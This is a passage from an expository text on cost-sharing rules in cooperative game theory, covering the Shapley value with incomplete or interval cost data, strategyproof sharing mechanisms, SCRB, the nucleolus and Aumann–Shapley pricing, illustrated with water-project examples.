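| Players with the same effect on every group's cost pay the same | Players who always appear together pay the same |
| A player who never adds to the cost pays nothing | A player who never appears pays nothing |
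| Splitting two cost accounts separately makes no difference | Splitting two sets of observations separately and averaging makes no difference |

The third change is the most important in practice. Suppose a map app uses 10 units of power whenever it runs and a clock app uses none. In a third of the observations only the map is running, in a third only the clock, and in a third both. The data-dependent value assigns (10 + 5)/3 = 5 units to the map and (0 + 5)/3 = 1.67 to the clock. The ordinary Shapley value would assign nothing to the clock, because the clock never adds to the power used.

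Any log of reasonable length gives a good estimate of the data-dependent value, whatever the cost function. This value suits someone who has to divide a series of actual bills and is content to split each one equally among those present. It doesn't help the three towns, because the only group they will ever observe is all three together, and the rule would then divide the bill equally.

### Tables with gaps

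When no log exists, a planner may be able to estimate the costs of only some of the groups. Research on such partly specified cost functions goes back to the early 1990s. In *Player-centered incomplete cooperative games*, Černý and Grabisch (2023) ask what the missing costs could be, given what is known about the cost function in general, and what the charges would be in each case.

Suppose the three towns know their stand-alone costs and the cost for all three together, but not the cost for any pair. Cooperation among all three saves 1.6 million dollars. If costs are subadditive, each pair saves between zero and 1.6 million. A's share of the saving is largest, at 1.07 million, if A can save the full 1.6 million with either B or C, and B and C save nothing without A. A's share is zero if B and C save the full 1.6 million without A, and A saves nothing with either one alone.

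If the towns also know that costs are concave, no town can get more than half of the saving. When A joins first it saves nothing, and when it joins last it saves at most 1.6 million. Concavity also limits what A saves by joining B plus what it saves by joining C to 1.6 million in total. Pairing each order with its reverse therefore gives A at most 0.8 million on average. The possible charges, in millions of dollars, are:

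| What the towns know | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone costs and total, subadditive | 5.43 to 6.50 | 3.13 to 4.20 | 0.43 to 1.50 |
| Stand-alone costs and total, concave | 5.70 to 6.50 | 3.40 to 4.20 | 0.70 to 1.50 |
| All seven costs | 6.03 | 3.53 | 1.03 |

*Approximations of solution concepts of cooperative games* (Černý, 2022) concludes that one player might receive the entire saving when costs are concave, but the cost functions behind that result are not concave. For the three towns, they would have B add 2.6 million dollars when it joins A, and 4.2 million when it joins A and C. The paper also gives a formula for a narrower class, in which every Harsanyi term for two or more players is a saving or zero. That formula does agree with the limit of one half, because it divides each saving equally among at least two players.

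The planner needs a single set of charges rather than a range, so Housman looks for rules that produce one when the costs are known for only some group sizes. The *reduced Shapley value* calculates a player's share one group size at a time. For each known size, it takes the average cost of the groups that contain the player minus the average cost of those that don't. It then adds up these differences and divides by n, treating the difference for every unknown size as zero.

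With only stand-alone costs and the total, C would pay

(1.5 − (6.5 + 4.2)/2 + 10.6)/3 = 2.25 million dollars,

which is 0.75 million more than its own plant would cost. The *normalized Shapley value* avoids this by charging each player its stand-alone cost and applying the reduced rule only to the savings. In this case, it divides the 1.6 million equally:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced Shapley value | 4.75 | 3.60 | 2.25 |
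| Normalized Shapley value | 5.97 | 3.67 | 0.97 |
| Shapley value with all seven costs | 6.03 | 3.53 | 1.03 |

The reduced rule keeps a version of strong monotonicity, but its charges depend on whether the planner includes direct costs in the table. The normalized rule avoids this dependence but loses that form of monotonicity. Housman proves that when the table has gaps, no linear and symmetric rule can generally have both properties, and prefers the normalized rule. That seems right for dividing a bill, because a town's charge shouldn't depend on where the planner lists its local water mains.

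Neither rule makes full use of what the known figures imply about the missing ones. Housman gives an example with six players who share savings. The planner has no figures for groups of three or four, but if merging groups never reduces their combined savings, the known figures leave only one possible value for each missing one. The first player's Shapley share is 62 when calculated from the completed table, while the reduced value, which ignores this inference, is 41. A planner should therefore fill in the missing figures, or narrow their possible range, before applying any rule.

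It also matters which group sizes are missing. Suppose a planner knows the stand-alone costs, the cost of every group that lacks one player, and that costs are subadditive. Housman asks whether a linear, symmetric rule can always charge nothing to a player who must be a dummy whatever the missing costs are. It can if the missing sizes form an unbroken run starting with pairs. With six players, the normalized value meets this condition when only the costs of groups of two and three are missing. If the planner knows the costs of pairs but not of groups of three and four, no such rule meets it. It is therefore better to estimate costs from the largest groups downward than to estimate the pairs and leave a gap in the middle.

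*A New Value for Cooperative Games on Intersection-Closed Systems* (2025) allows costs to be missing in patterns that don't depend on group size. It builds a *uniform-dividend value* from Harsanyi terms, provided that whenever the costs of two groups are known, the cost of the group of players they share is known too. Planners who know the cost of serving A and B together and the cost of serving B and C together would also need the cost of serving B alone.

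### Costs given as ranges

An engineer may prefer to give a low and a high figure for each group. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Meca and Ozcan (2025), in *Cost allocations in interval inventory situations*, use such intervals to share costs among firms that order stock together. Each firm's demand is uncertain, so the cost of every group is an interval. Under their *interval Shapley rule*, they calculate the shares once with all the low figures and once with all the high ones. They apply the method to perfume sold at seven Spanish airports.

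In their example, each of three firms has a range for the number of orders it would place per unit of time on its own: 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and 3 to 5. If an order costs 1, a group's cost is twice the square root of the sum of its members' squared order numbers. The joint cost is between 7.48 and 14.14, and the rule gives these shares:

| Firm | Low demand everywhere | High demand everywhere |
|---|---|---|
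| 1 | 0.89 | 3.06 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 4.63 |
| 3 | 4.26 | 6.46 |

Each column adds up to the joint cost, which makes the intervals convenient for budgeting, but they don't contain every share a firm might have to pay. Firm 1's share is 3.67 if its demand is high and the others' is low, and 0.79 in the opposite case. The intervals describe what happens if demand rises or falls for everyone together, as it might when passenger numbers change at every airport. They understate the uncertainty if demand can rise at one airport and fall at another.

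The rule also requires that the uncertainty never shrink as a group grows. This is plausible before a project starts, since larger projects usually have wider cost ranges. Once the bill has arrived, the total is certain but the smaller groups' costs are still uncertain, so the condition fails and the rule is undefined. Towns dividing a known bill need the other calculation, in which estimates can err in different directions.

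### Which estimates to improve first

Uncertainty about costs also makes agreement harder, because each party can assume whichever possible costs favor it most. *Reducing Optimism Bias in Incomplete Cooperative Games* (Úradník, Sychrovský and colleagues, 2024) measures the problem by adding up the most that each player could hope for and subtracting what is available. If the three towns know only their stand-alone costs and the total, each can hope to save 1.07 million dollars. That adds up to 3.2 million, twice the actual saving.

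Úradník and colleagues show that this gap is a sum over the groups, where each group contributes the width of its cost range divided by the number of groups of its size. The same weighting determines how much money an error moves, so it gives planners a simple way to rank estimates. If all the ranges are equally wide in a six-player problem, the six stand-alone costs and the costs of the six groups that lack one player account for 40 percent of the gap, although they are 12 of the 62 uncertain figures.

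The order in which groups are studied can make a large difference. In randomly generated five-player games equivalent to concave costs, Úradník and colleagues started from the stand-alone figures and the total, which left 25 figures unknown. Revealing five of these closed about 99 percent of the gap, and the best ones to reveal were those for groups that lacked one player. In games with many players, revealing only the figures for such groups still left very little uncertainty. The results may be weaker for real costs, since the Skåne costs were not concave. The gap also closed more slowly in a second family of games, with one factory owner and identical workers.

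Finding the best sequence is impractical. With five players, the search took about 60 hours for twelve steps, and the researchers estimated that six players would take more than 100 years. At each step, choosing the single group that narrows the gap most did almost as well and was far quicker.

A planner for the three towns could proceed as follows. Ask the engineers for a range for each plant instead of a single figure, and get the towns to agree on the assumptions before anyone calculates the shares. Suppose the stand-alone plants could each cost 0.1 million dollars more or less than estimated, and the two-town plants for A and B and for B and C could each be off by 0.2 million. The cost of serving A and C is the sum of two stand-alone costs, so its errors come from those. All the combinations of these errors satisfy subadditivity, so there is nothing to rule out. The error formulas then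 show how far each estimate could move each share, in millions of dollars:

| Estimate | Possible error | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's own plant | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0 |
| B's own plant | 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| C's own plant | 0.1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Plant for A and B | 0.2 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.067 |
| Plant for B and C | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
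| All errors at their worst | | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.167 |

The planner should report these results as ranges: 5.87 to 6.20 million for A, 3.33 to 3.73 million for B, and 0.87 to 1.20 million for C. Quoting C's charge as 1.033 million would suggest more precision than the estimates have.

C's share depends most on the estimated cost of a plant for A and B, and A's share depends most on that of a plant for B and C. Those two plants should therefore be studied in detail first. If the study settled both figures, the possible error would fall to $67,000 for A and C and $133,000 for B. A study of B's own plant can wait, because it could change no town's bill by more than about $33,000, the smallest effect of any estimate in the table.

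## When users can refuse the charge or misstate their needs

Even an accurate cost table does not show what the water is worth to each town. This did not matter while all three towns were sure to take the water. Young notes that the usual calculation assumes the set of customers is fixed, but that people may refuse to pay if the charge exceeds the benefit.

Suppose the water is worth 7.0 million dollars a year to A, 3.8 million to B and 0.9 million to C. Serving all three costs 10.6 million and provides water worth 11.7 million, for a net gain of 1.1 million. Serving only A gains 0.5 million, as does serving only A and B, and serving any other group would cost more than its water is worth. The planner should therefore serve everyone. But C's Shapley charge of 1.03 million exceeds the 0.9 million the water is worth to C, so C will decline, even though including C adds only 0.3 million to the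 cost of serving A and B.

The planner could ask the towns what the water is worth to them before setting the charges. But if a higher answer leads to a higher charge, each town has a reason to understate that value.

### Quote a share, drop those who decline, and repeat

Moulin and Shenker (1996), in *Strategyproof Sharing of Submodular Access Costs*, use the Shapley value to decide both who gets the service and what they pay:

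1. Each user reports the most it would pay.
2. The planner calculates the Shapley shares for all the users.
3. The planner drops every user whose share exceeds its report.
4. The planner recalculates the shares for the users who remain and returns to step 3, until nobody else drops out.
5. The remaining users receive the service and pay their latest shares. The others pay nothing.

With honest reports, the three towns would get these quotes, in millions of dollars:

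| Round | A's share | B's share | C's share | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.03 | 3.53 | 1.03 | C |
| 2 | 6.30 | 4.00 | – | B |
| 3 | 6.50 | – | – | nobody |

Only A gets water, from its own plant. A's charge covers the cost exactly, as the charges would for any group that remained, but the net gain is 0.5 million dollars instead of 1.1 million.

A town's report determines how long it stays in the process, but not its share of the cost for any given group of remaining towns. C could stay in by reporting 1.1 million, but it would then pay 1.03 million for water worth 0.9 million. A town that understated its value would gain nothing and could lose water at a price it would have accepted. Economists call a mechanism *strategyproof* if honest reporting is at least as good for each user as any other report, whatever the other users do.

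This depends on shares never falling when another user leaves. Otherwise a user might accept a quote above its limit, hoping for a lower one later.

### Why groups cannot gain by misreporting together

The same condition also protects the mechanism against groups of users who misreport together. Suppose such a group makes at least one member better off and none worse off. Now imagine serving everyone who would get the service under either the honest or the false reports. Since shares never rise when users join, each user would pay no more than in the outcome where they got the service, and so would be willing to pay.

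With honest reports, the planner would therefore never have dropped any of these users. The first one to leave would have been quoted a charge for a group at least as large as the combined one, and that charge can't have exceeded what the user was willing to pay. So with honest reports the planner would already have served everyone in the combined group, at charges no higher than after the false reports, and nobody can have gained from misreporting.

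If costs are concave, a user's Shapley share never rises when someone else joins, because in any order of joining a newcomer can lower but never raise the cost that each of the others adds.

Moulin and Shenker also state a converse. Suppose a mechanism covers the cost exactly, never pays anyone to take part, never charges anyone more than their reported value, and serves anyone who reports a high enough value. If no group can gain by misreporting, the mechanism must give users the same net benefits as the procedure above does when used with some rule under which no remaining user's share falls as others leave. The Shapley value meets this condition when costs are concave, but the nucleolus sometimes does not.

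The protection can disappear when costs are not concave. In Young's example with three identical players, each pays 3.67 if all three take part but only 3.5 if one leaves. Suppose the service is worth 3.6 to each player, and the planner asks them one at a time. If the first player answers honestly, it drops out. If it instead claims a value of 3.7, the next player drops out, each remaining player's share falls to 3.5, and the first player gains 0.1.

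The guarantee also does not cover side payments. In the waterworks, A and B would together gain about 0.73 million dollars if C stayed in. They could pay C the 0.13 million it would lose by overstating its value and still gain 0.6 million. That deal would restore the whole net gain the mechanism had lost, so such collusion is not necessarily harmful.

### How much the mechanism can lose

Consider a facility that costs 1 however many people use it. Four users value it at just under 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The first quote is 1/4 each, so the user with the lowest value leaves. The remaining three would each pay 1/3, and the next user leaves. The last two would pay 1/2 each, and after one of them leaves, the other would have to pay the full cost. Everyone drops out, although serving all four would produce a net gain of almost

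1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 − 1 = 1.083.

With n users, the corresponding loss approaches 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n times the cost of the facility. This multiple is about 1.93 for 10 users and 4.19 for 100. It grows without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of n.

If the cost function is concave and adding users never lowers the cost, the largest possible loss is the full group's potential minus the full group's cost. The three towns' potential is 11.533 million dollars, so the loss can be at most 0.933 million. The loss approaches this limit when each town's value is just below the share that makes it leave. If C leaves first, then B, then A, those shares are 1.033, 4.0 and 6.5 million, which add up to 11.533 million. If the towns leave in the order A, B, C, the shares are 6.033, 4.0 and 1.5 million, which add up to the same total.

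That equality gives the Shapley value the smallest worst-case loss of any rule that covers costs. If users leave in random order, each member of a remaining group of s users is equally likely to leave next, so the average share of the user who leaves is the group's cost divided by s, however the rule divides that cost. The sum of the leaving shares, averaged over all orders, is therefore the same for every such rule and equals the potential. The Shapley value gives this sum in every order, while any other rule exceeds it in some order and so has a larger worst-case loss.

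Moulin and Shenker prove this for all rules whose shares never fall as users leave. One alternative fixes an order of priority and charges each user the cost they add to serving the users ahead of them. For the facility that costs 1, the first remaining user must pay the full cost. If all four users value it at just under 1, they refuse one after another, and the loss approaches 3, compared with at most 1.083 under the Shapley value.

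*Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* (Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to a larger class of mechanisms for a facility like this one, whose cost doesn't depend on the number of users. It shows that the Shapley mechanism has the smallest worst-case loss among all deterministic mechanisms that are truthful, cover the cost exactly and treat equal users equally.

In these worst cases, every user values the service at slightly less than the price they are quoted. Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, show that the loss matters less when the service is worth much more than it costs. If the best choice is to serve four users, and the net gain is at least five times the cost, the Shapley mechanism obtains at least 78 percent of that gain. There is no such guarantee when the service is barely worth providing. They cite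 a proof that every truthful mechanism whose charges cover the cost but never exceed some fixed multiple of it sometimes serves nobody when service would have been worthwhile.

### Serving the right users at a loss

A planner with access to other money could instead serve the group with the largest net gain. To keep users honest, the planner charges each user the lowest value it could have reported and still received the service. This charge equals the user's reported value minus the amount its presence adds to the total net gain.

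In the waterworks example, A's presence raises the net gain from zero to 1.1 million dollars, so A pays 7.0 − 1.1 = 5.9 million. B and C each raise it by 0.6 million. The two mechanisms give these results, in millions of dollars:

| | Shapley mechanism | Mechanism that serves the right users |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| B pays | no service | 3.2 |
| C pays | no service | 0.3 |
| Total collected | 6.5 | 9.4 |
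| Cost | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Net gain | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The second mechanism leaves a deficit of 1.2 million dollars. If every town valued the water highly enough, the charges would fall to the last-in charges of 5.3, 2.6 and 0.3 million, and the deficit would reach its maximum of 2.4 million. The mechanism collects nothing for the four-user facility, because the facility would still be worth building if any one of the users were left out.

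Moulin and Shenker show that with two or three users, the largest possible loss under the Shapley mechanism never exceeds the largest possible deficit. With more users, either can be larger. For a single shared facility, the deficit is at most the cost of the facility, while the Shapley loss can exceed that cost with four or more users. The two amounts are not equivalent, because someone else can pay a deficit, while a loss is a benefit that nobody receives because the planner doesn't provide the service.

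Users can also exploit the second mechanism by colluding. Suppose serving either of two users alone costs 6, serving both costs 8, and each values the service at 5. Each pays 3. If one of them reports a value of 7, that user's charge stays at 3 but the other's falls to 2. If both report 7, each pays 2 and the deficit doubles from 2 to 4. This is essentially the only mechanism that always serves the right users, gives no user acting alone a reason to misreport, and has no negative charges or forced participation, so a planner can't remove the weakness by adjusting the charges.

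### Why no mechanism does everything

An example with two users shows the conflict among covering the cost, serving the right users and keeping reports honest. Suppose a facility costs 1 and each user values it at 0.8. The planner should build it, because it is worth 1.6 in total. If one user reports 0.8, the planner will still build for both as long as the other reports at least 0.2. If the charge were higher than 0.2, a user whose true value was between 0.2 and the charge would do better to report less than 0.2 and go without. The planner can therefore collect only 0.2 from each user, which covers 0.4 of the cost.

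This argument assumes that a user without the service pays nothing. In a chapter of Young's volume, Theodore Groves gives a more general result for a firm that must decide how much of a shared service, such as computing, to provide to all its divisions. Head office doesn't know what the service is worth to each division, and it judges managers on their divisions' revenues less their charges. Groves concludes that no scheme can always charge exactly the full cost, choose the best quantity and make it in every manager's interest to report correctly.

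A firm that gives up exact cost recovery can keep reports honest and choose the right quantity. One such scheme always collects at least the full cost, and another covers it on average if head office knows how likely the different values are. A scheme that never runs a deficit can leave some participants worse off than they would be without the service, so it suits divisions, which usually have to take part, better than independent towns.

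### Bidding for service

Young (1980), in *Cost Allocation and Demand Revelation in Public Enterprises*, instead drops the requirement that users report honestly. Each user submits a sealed bid, and a regulator announces the group whose total bids most exceed the cost of serving it. Users can then revise their bids, without knowing which round will be the last. After the last round, users in the chosen group pay their final bids.

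Users have an incentive to bid less than the service is worth to them. But Young proves that, for any cost function and a suitable way of breaking ties, there is a set of bids at which no group of users can all gain by changing their bids together. At any such *strong equilibrium*, the regulator serves the right users and the bids cover the cost.

Young illustrates this with the Tennessee Valley figures, supposing that the joint project is worth 125,000 thousand dollars to navigation, 150,000 to flood control and 275,000 to power. Honest bids would not last, because each purpose could bid 10,000 less and still be part of the project. If navigation lowers its bid as far as it can, followed by flood control and then power, the result is an equilibrium. The amounts are in thousands of dollars:

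| Purpose | Value | Final bid | Shapley charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 125,000 | 45,214 | 117,829 |
| Flood control | 150,000 | 117,274 | 100,756.5 |
| Power | 275,000 | 250,096 | 193,998.5 |
| Total | 550,000 | 412,584 | 412,584 |

The final bids equal the incremental costs when power joins first, flood control second and navigation last. Navigation pays the least relative to the Shapley charges because it lowered its bid first. The Shapley charges and many other divisions would also be equilibria. The bidding can therefore identify the right users but divide the cost in a way they would not consider fair.

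The bids may also exceed the cost. In another of Young's examples, the best choice is to supply five of six towns, at a cost of 40. Supplying any four costs 30, so the fifth adds 10. At the equilibrium, each of the five pays 10, which leaves a surplus of 10. Returning the surplus could encourage towns to bid too much, although Young doubts that the effect would be large. With concave costs, the equilibrium bids cover the cost exactly.

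Reaching an equilibrium can also be difficult. If all six towns bid zero, none of them can gain by raising its bid alone, because serving one town costs 20 and the highest value is 18. Young expects that the excluded towns would probably raise their bids at the same time. In one experiment with Swedish cost data, six players knew only their own values and learned only which group was winning. Within ten rounds, their bids came within about 0.3 percent of a division in the core. This result is encouraging, but the proof doesn't guarantee that other bidders would do the same.

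### Customers who hide their flexibility

Users may also misstate what they need, which changes the cost table. Pourpouneh and Rajabighamchi (2026), in *Cost Sharing with Hidden Time Flexibility*, study customers who share a service that costs F each time it runs, such as a truck to a port. Each customer reports a period in which its load can leave. The operator must serve everyone, but customers with overlapping periods can share a truck. A customer may report a shorter period than the true one, but won't claim extra dates, because the truck might then come when the load isn't ready.

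Suppose three customers can accept dates 0 to 2, 1 to 4, and 3 to 5. The second can share a truck with either of the others, but those two can't share with each other, so the operator needs two trucks, each costing F. The only division in the core is (F, 0, F). The second customer pays nothing because it adds no truck once the other two have joined.

The Shapley shares are 5F/6, F/3 and 5F/6. The second customer adds F if it joins first, which it does in a third of the joining orders, and nothing otherwise. The first two customers together pay 7F/6, although a single truck could serve them for F, so the Shapley value is not in the core. The costs are not concave, because the first customer adds nothing if it joins after the second alone but adds F if it joins after both others.

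A customer acting alone cannot lower its Shapley share by hiding flexibility. Reporting a shorter period than it could accept can raise the cost of groups that include it, but doesn't change the cost of groups without it. Its incremental costs therefore rise or stay the same, and so does its share.

However, two customers can gain together. Suppose the first reports 0 to 0.5 and the third reports 3.5 to 5. The first can no longer share a truck with anyone, and the Shapley shares become F, F/2 and F/2. The first customer pays F/6 more and the third pays F/3 less, which leaves them F/6 to split after the third compensates the first. The nucleolus is easier to exploit, because the same reports change its charges from (F, 0, F) to (F, F/2, F/2), saving the third customer F/2 at no cost to the first.

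Staying in the core can reward misreporting even when it wastes money. Pourpouneh and Rajabighamchi give an example with five firms and a cost of $100 per truck. Their true periods are 0 to 2, 1 to 4, 3 to 7, 6 to 9 and 8 to 11, so three trucks are enough. If firms 1, 3 and 5 shorten theirs to 0 to 0.5, 3.5 to 6.5 and 10 to 11, the operator needs four. There is only one division in the core in each case. The table compares it with the Shapley shares, calculated from the same periods, in dollars:

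| Firm | Core, true periods | Core, false periods | Shapley, true periods | Shapley, false periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 78.3 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 100 | 36.7 | 83.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 78.3 | 100.0 |
| 1, 3 and 5 together | 300 | 200 | 226.7 | 233.3 |

Under the core division, the three firms' misreports raise the total cost of the service by $100. Those firms together pay $100 less, while firms 2 and 4 together pay $200 more. Under the Shapley value, the same misreports would cost the three firms $6.70.

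Some rules in the core prevent individual customers from gaining by shortening their stated periods. Under one such rule, a truck goes out on the last date acceptable to the waiting customer whose period ends soonest. That customer pays F, everyone else who can go that day goes free, and the process repeats for those still waiting. This rule is in the core for any number of customers. But a rule in the core can prevent groups from lowering their combined payment only if there are at most three customers. This limit holds even if each customer hides only a tiny part of its period. With 40 customers, some group can save at least 5F under any rule in the core.

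The operator may be able to verify one end of each customer's period, for example from warehouse records that show when a load was ready. If it can verify the same end for every customer, a suitable rule exists for up to five customers. If that end is also the same date for everyone, such as a common cutoff at the port, one truck can serve them all and equal shares are safe for any number of customers. The operator can also settle for a weaker guarantee, that no group can hide flexibility so that at least one member pays less and none pays more. With one end verified, some rule in the core provides this for any number of customers, but a group could still gain if its members compensated one another.

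## Choosing between the Shapley value and other rules

After settling the players and their costs, a planner has to choose a rule. The main alternatives to the Shapley value differ in how much of the cost table they use, from only the total to every entry.

### Dividing by population or use

A proportional rule needs only the total cost and one outside measure. If player i has population wᵢ, it pays

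c(N) × wᵢ / (sum of all the players' populations).

In the waterworks example, A has 100,000 residents, B has 40,000 and C has 10,000. If the cost is divided by population, they pay 7.07, 2.83 and 0.71 million dollars. If it is divided by water use, they pay 7.42, 2.54 and 0.64 million. A is overcharged in both cases, and under the division by water use B also pays slightly less than the 2.6 million it adds to the cost of serving the other two.

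### Separable costs, remaining benefits

The *separable costs, remaining benefits* method (SCRB) starts with the last-in charges and then divides what they leave unpaid:

1. Charge each player its separable cost, which is the engineers' name for the cost it adds by joining last.
2. Find the most that each player could justify spending. This is its stand-alone cost or the value of the project to it, whichever is lower.
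3. Subtract the separable cost to get the player's remaining benefit.
4. Divide the rest of the bill in proportion to the remaining benefits.

If the water is worth at least the stand-alone cost to every town, the calculation in millions of dollars is:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone cost | 6.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Separable cost | 5.3 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 8.2 |
| Remaining benefit | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
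| Share of the unpaid 2.4 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 2.4 |
| SCRB charge | 6.02 | 3.56 | 1.02 | 10.6 |

These charges are within 0.03 million of the Shapley charges, but SCRB can also account for what the water is worth. Suppose it is worth 7.0 million to A, 3.8 million to B and 0.9 million to C, the values at which C refused its Shapley charge. The remaining benefits become 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6 million, and the charges become 6.26, 3.56 and 0.78 million. Now C pays less than the water is worth to it, so all three towns stay in. However, C could lower its bill further by claiming a lower value, so the method works best when outsiders can check the benefits.

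With three players, SCRB passes the stand-alone test whenever any division can, provided that the benefits are at least as large as the stand-alone costs. Each player then pays at least its separable cost and at most its stand-alone cost. No pair overpays either, because that would require the third player to pay less than its separable cost. With more players, some groups can overpay even when every player's payment is within these limits. Tijs and Driessen (1986), in *Game Theory and Cost Allocation Problems*, attribute this to SCRB ignoring the costs of groups of intermediate size.

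SCRB needs 2n + 1 cost figures for n players. For three players that is all seven, the same as for the Shapley value, so SCRB saves work only with four or more players, which is also when it can fail the test.

Accountants also arrived at the SCRB calculation, for sharing costs among the divisions of a firm. Biddle and Steinberg, in Young's volume, give an example in which three divisions share a $500 service and spend a further $50, $100 and $750 of their own to use it. Their cheapest alternatives to sharing would cost $400, $600 and $1,000. Moriarity's 1975 method charges each division the same fraction of the cost of its alternative, for totals of $280, $420 and $700. The third division's total is less than the $750 it adds to the joint cost, so the other two subsidize it. Balachandran and Ramakrishnan later corrected the method, and their version gives totals of $209, $327 and $864, the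 same as SCRB.

### The nucleolus and its variants

The nucleolus is the division of costs that makes the smallest saving of any group as large as possible. A group's saving is its stand-alone cost minus what its members pay. If several divisions tie, the nucleolus is the one with the largest next-smallest saving, and so on.

The three towns save 1.6 million dollars in total, so at least one must save 0.533 million or less. An equal split reaches that limit, and every pair then saves more than that, so the nucleolus charges are 5.97, 3.67 and 0.97 million. Larger problems usually require linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under constraints.

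The result depends on how the planner measures a group's saving. The *per capita nucleolus* divides it by the number of players in the group, which gives charges of 6.1, 3.4 and 1.1 million. The *proportional nucleolus* compares the members' total saving with what their group could have saved by itself. It charges 6.5, 2.6 and 1.5 million, so B receives the entire saving. Young and colleagues explain that B effectively has a veto, because A and C can't save anything without B. But A and C might question joining a project that saves them nothing.

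All three versions stay in the core when it is not empty, but the per capita version can give part of the saving to a player who contributes nothing to it.

### Six units in Skåne

Young and colleagues applied these rules to the Swedish water project, whose joint cost was 83.82 million crowns. The table gives the charges in millions of crowns, with each unit's stand-alone and last-in costs for comparison:

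| | H | K | L | M | T | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 21.00 | 3.19 | 8.22 | 34.22 | 7.07 | 10.13 |
| Added water demand | 16.01 | 7.30 | 6.87 | 28.48 | 12.08 | 13.07 |
| SCRB | 13.28 | 5.62 | 10.90 | 16.66 | 17.82 | 19.54 |
| Shapley value | 10.71 | 6.61 | 10.37 | 16.94 | 19.18 | 20.01 |
| Nucleolus | 12.06 | 5.00 | 8.61 | 18.32 | 19.49 | 20.35 |
| Per capita nucleolus | 12.52 | 3.94 | 9.07 | 18.54 | 19.71 | 20.03 |
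| Proportional nucleolus | 12.46 | 3.52 | 8.67 | 18.82 | 19.99 | 20.36 |
| Stand-alone cost | 17.08 | 10.91 | 15.88 | 20.81 | 21.98 | 21.95 |
| Last-in cost | 9.85 | 0.82 | 6.40 | 12.89 | 14.06 | 17.36 |

Dividing by population charges M 13.41 million more than it would pay alone, and H 3.92 million more. Both have many residents and own lake systems that make their water cheap. A and T have fewer residents but lie far from the lakes, and they pay little more than half of what they add to the cost. Dividing by added water demand doesn't overcharge H, but M still pays 7.67 million more than it would alone.

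SCRB charges no single unit more than its stand-alone cost, but it overcharges some groups. H, K and L would pay 29.80 million, although they could supply themselves for 27.26 million. This happens because SCRB is based on the cost of adding M and T one at a time, not together. Adding either is fairly cheap when the other is already in the system, and their separable costs total 26.95 million. Adding both to the other four units costs 34.87 million, but SCRB charges M and T only 34.48 million in total.

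Tijs and Driessen propose a *cost gap* method based on the costs of every group. Each player still pays its separable cost, but the method limits its weight in dividing the rest. The limit is the smallest amount by which the cost of any group containing the player exceeds the sum of the members' separable costs. In Skåne, this changes only L's weight, from 9.48 to 8.75, and H, K and L together would still pay 29.65 million.

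The Shapley value charges the same three units 0.43 million, or 1.6 percent, more than their stand-alone cost, and it overcharges no other group. Under the nucleolus, those units save about 1.60 million, and no division could guarantee every group more. Suppose the six units are split into A alone, H with K and L, and M with T. Serving these three groups separately would cost 88.62 million, which is 4.80 million more than the joint system. The three groups share that 4.80 million saving, so at least one of them must save 1.60 million or less.

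### Bills that fall when the total rises

The nucleolus has a fault too, because it lowers K's charge by 0.49 million crowns when the joint system runs 4 million over budget. No division of the resulting total, 87.82 million, passes the stand-alone test. Each unit belongs to three of these four groups: A, H and L together, all units but A, all units but H, and all units but L. The four groups' costs add up to 261.07 million, so under the test the units can pay at most a third of that in total, or 87.02 million.

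But any rule that stays in the core and starts K at 5.00 million must lower K's bill as costs rise, even before the core becomes empty. At a total of 87.02 million, H must pay at least the 13.05 million it adds, and L at least 9.60 million. H, K and L together may pay at most 27.26 million, so K can pay at most 4.61 million.

The two variants avoid this by charging K less at the start. The per capita nucleolus divides an overrun equally among the units, as the Shapley value does. The proportional nucleolus divides it in proportion to their savings, so K pays 1.20 million of the 4 million and A pays 0.25 million. Young and colleagues consider this fairer because the units that gain most from the project bear most of the unexpected cost.

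SCRB lowers K's bill by 0.16 million after the same overrun. Young's Tennessee Valley example shows why. A $3 million overrun there raises the separable cost of each of the three purposes by the full $3 million, or $9 million in total, so the remainder left to divide falls by $6 million. Power had been paying 64 percent of the remainder. Its separable cost rises by $3,000,000, but its share of the remainder falls by $3,169,000, so it pays $169,000 less.

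### When users choose how much to take

These rules treat each player as either served or not. A telephone company or a water utility usually needs a price per unit. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games with so many players that no single one matters, and economists later used it for pricing by treating each small unit of output as a player. If F(q) is the cost of producing the amounts q = (q₁, q₂, …), and q* is the planned output, the *Aumann–Shapley price* of product i is

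pᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂qᵢ (tq*) dt.

In this average of the product's marginal cost, t is the fraction of the whole plan produced so far. Suppose a plant makes x units of one product and y units of another at a cost of x² + xy. If it makes 2 units of the first and 4 of the second, the bill is 12. The marginal costs are 2x + y = 8 and x = 2, and charging them would collect 2 × 8 + 4 × 2 = 24, twice the bill. Both marginal costs rise from zero in proportion to t, so their averages are 4 and 1, and charging these averages would collect 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 12, exactly the bill.

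*Serial cost sharing*, which Hervé Moulin and Scott Shenker proposed in the early 1990s, treats large and small users differently. Suppose three farms pump 1, 2 and 3 units of water from the same source, and pumping Q units costs Q². The total is 36, and the Aumann–Shapley price is 6 per unit, so the farms pay 6, 12 and 18. The serial rule works upward from the smallest user:

- If every farm took 1 unit, the cost would be 9, so each pays 3.
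- Raising the two larger farms to 2 units each adds 16, so each of them pays another 8.
- Raising the largest farm to 3 units adds 11, which it pays alone.

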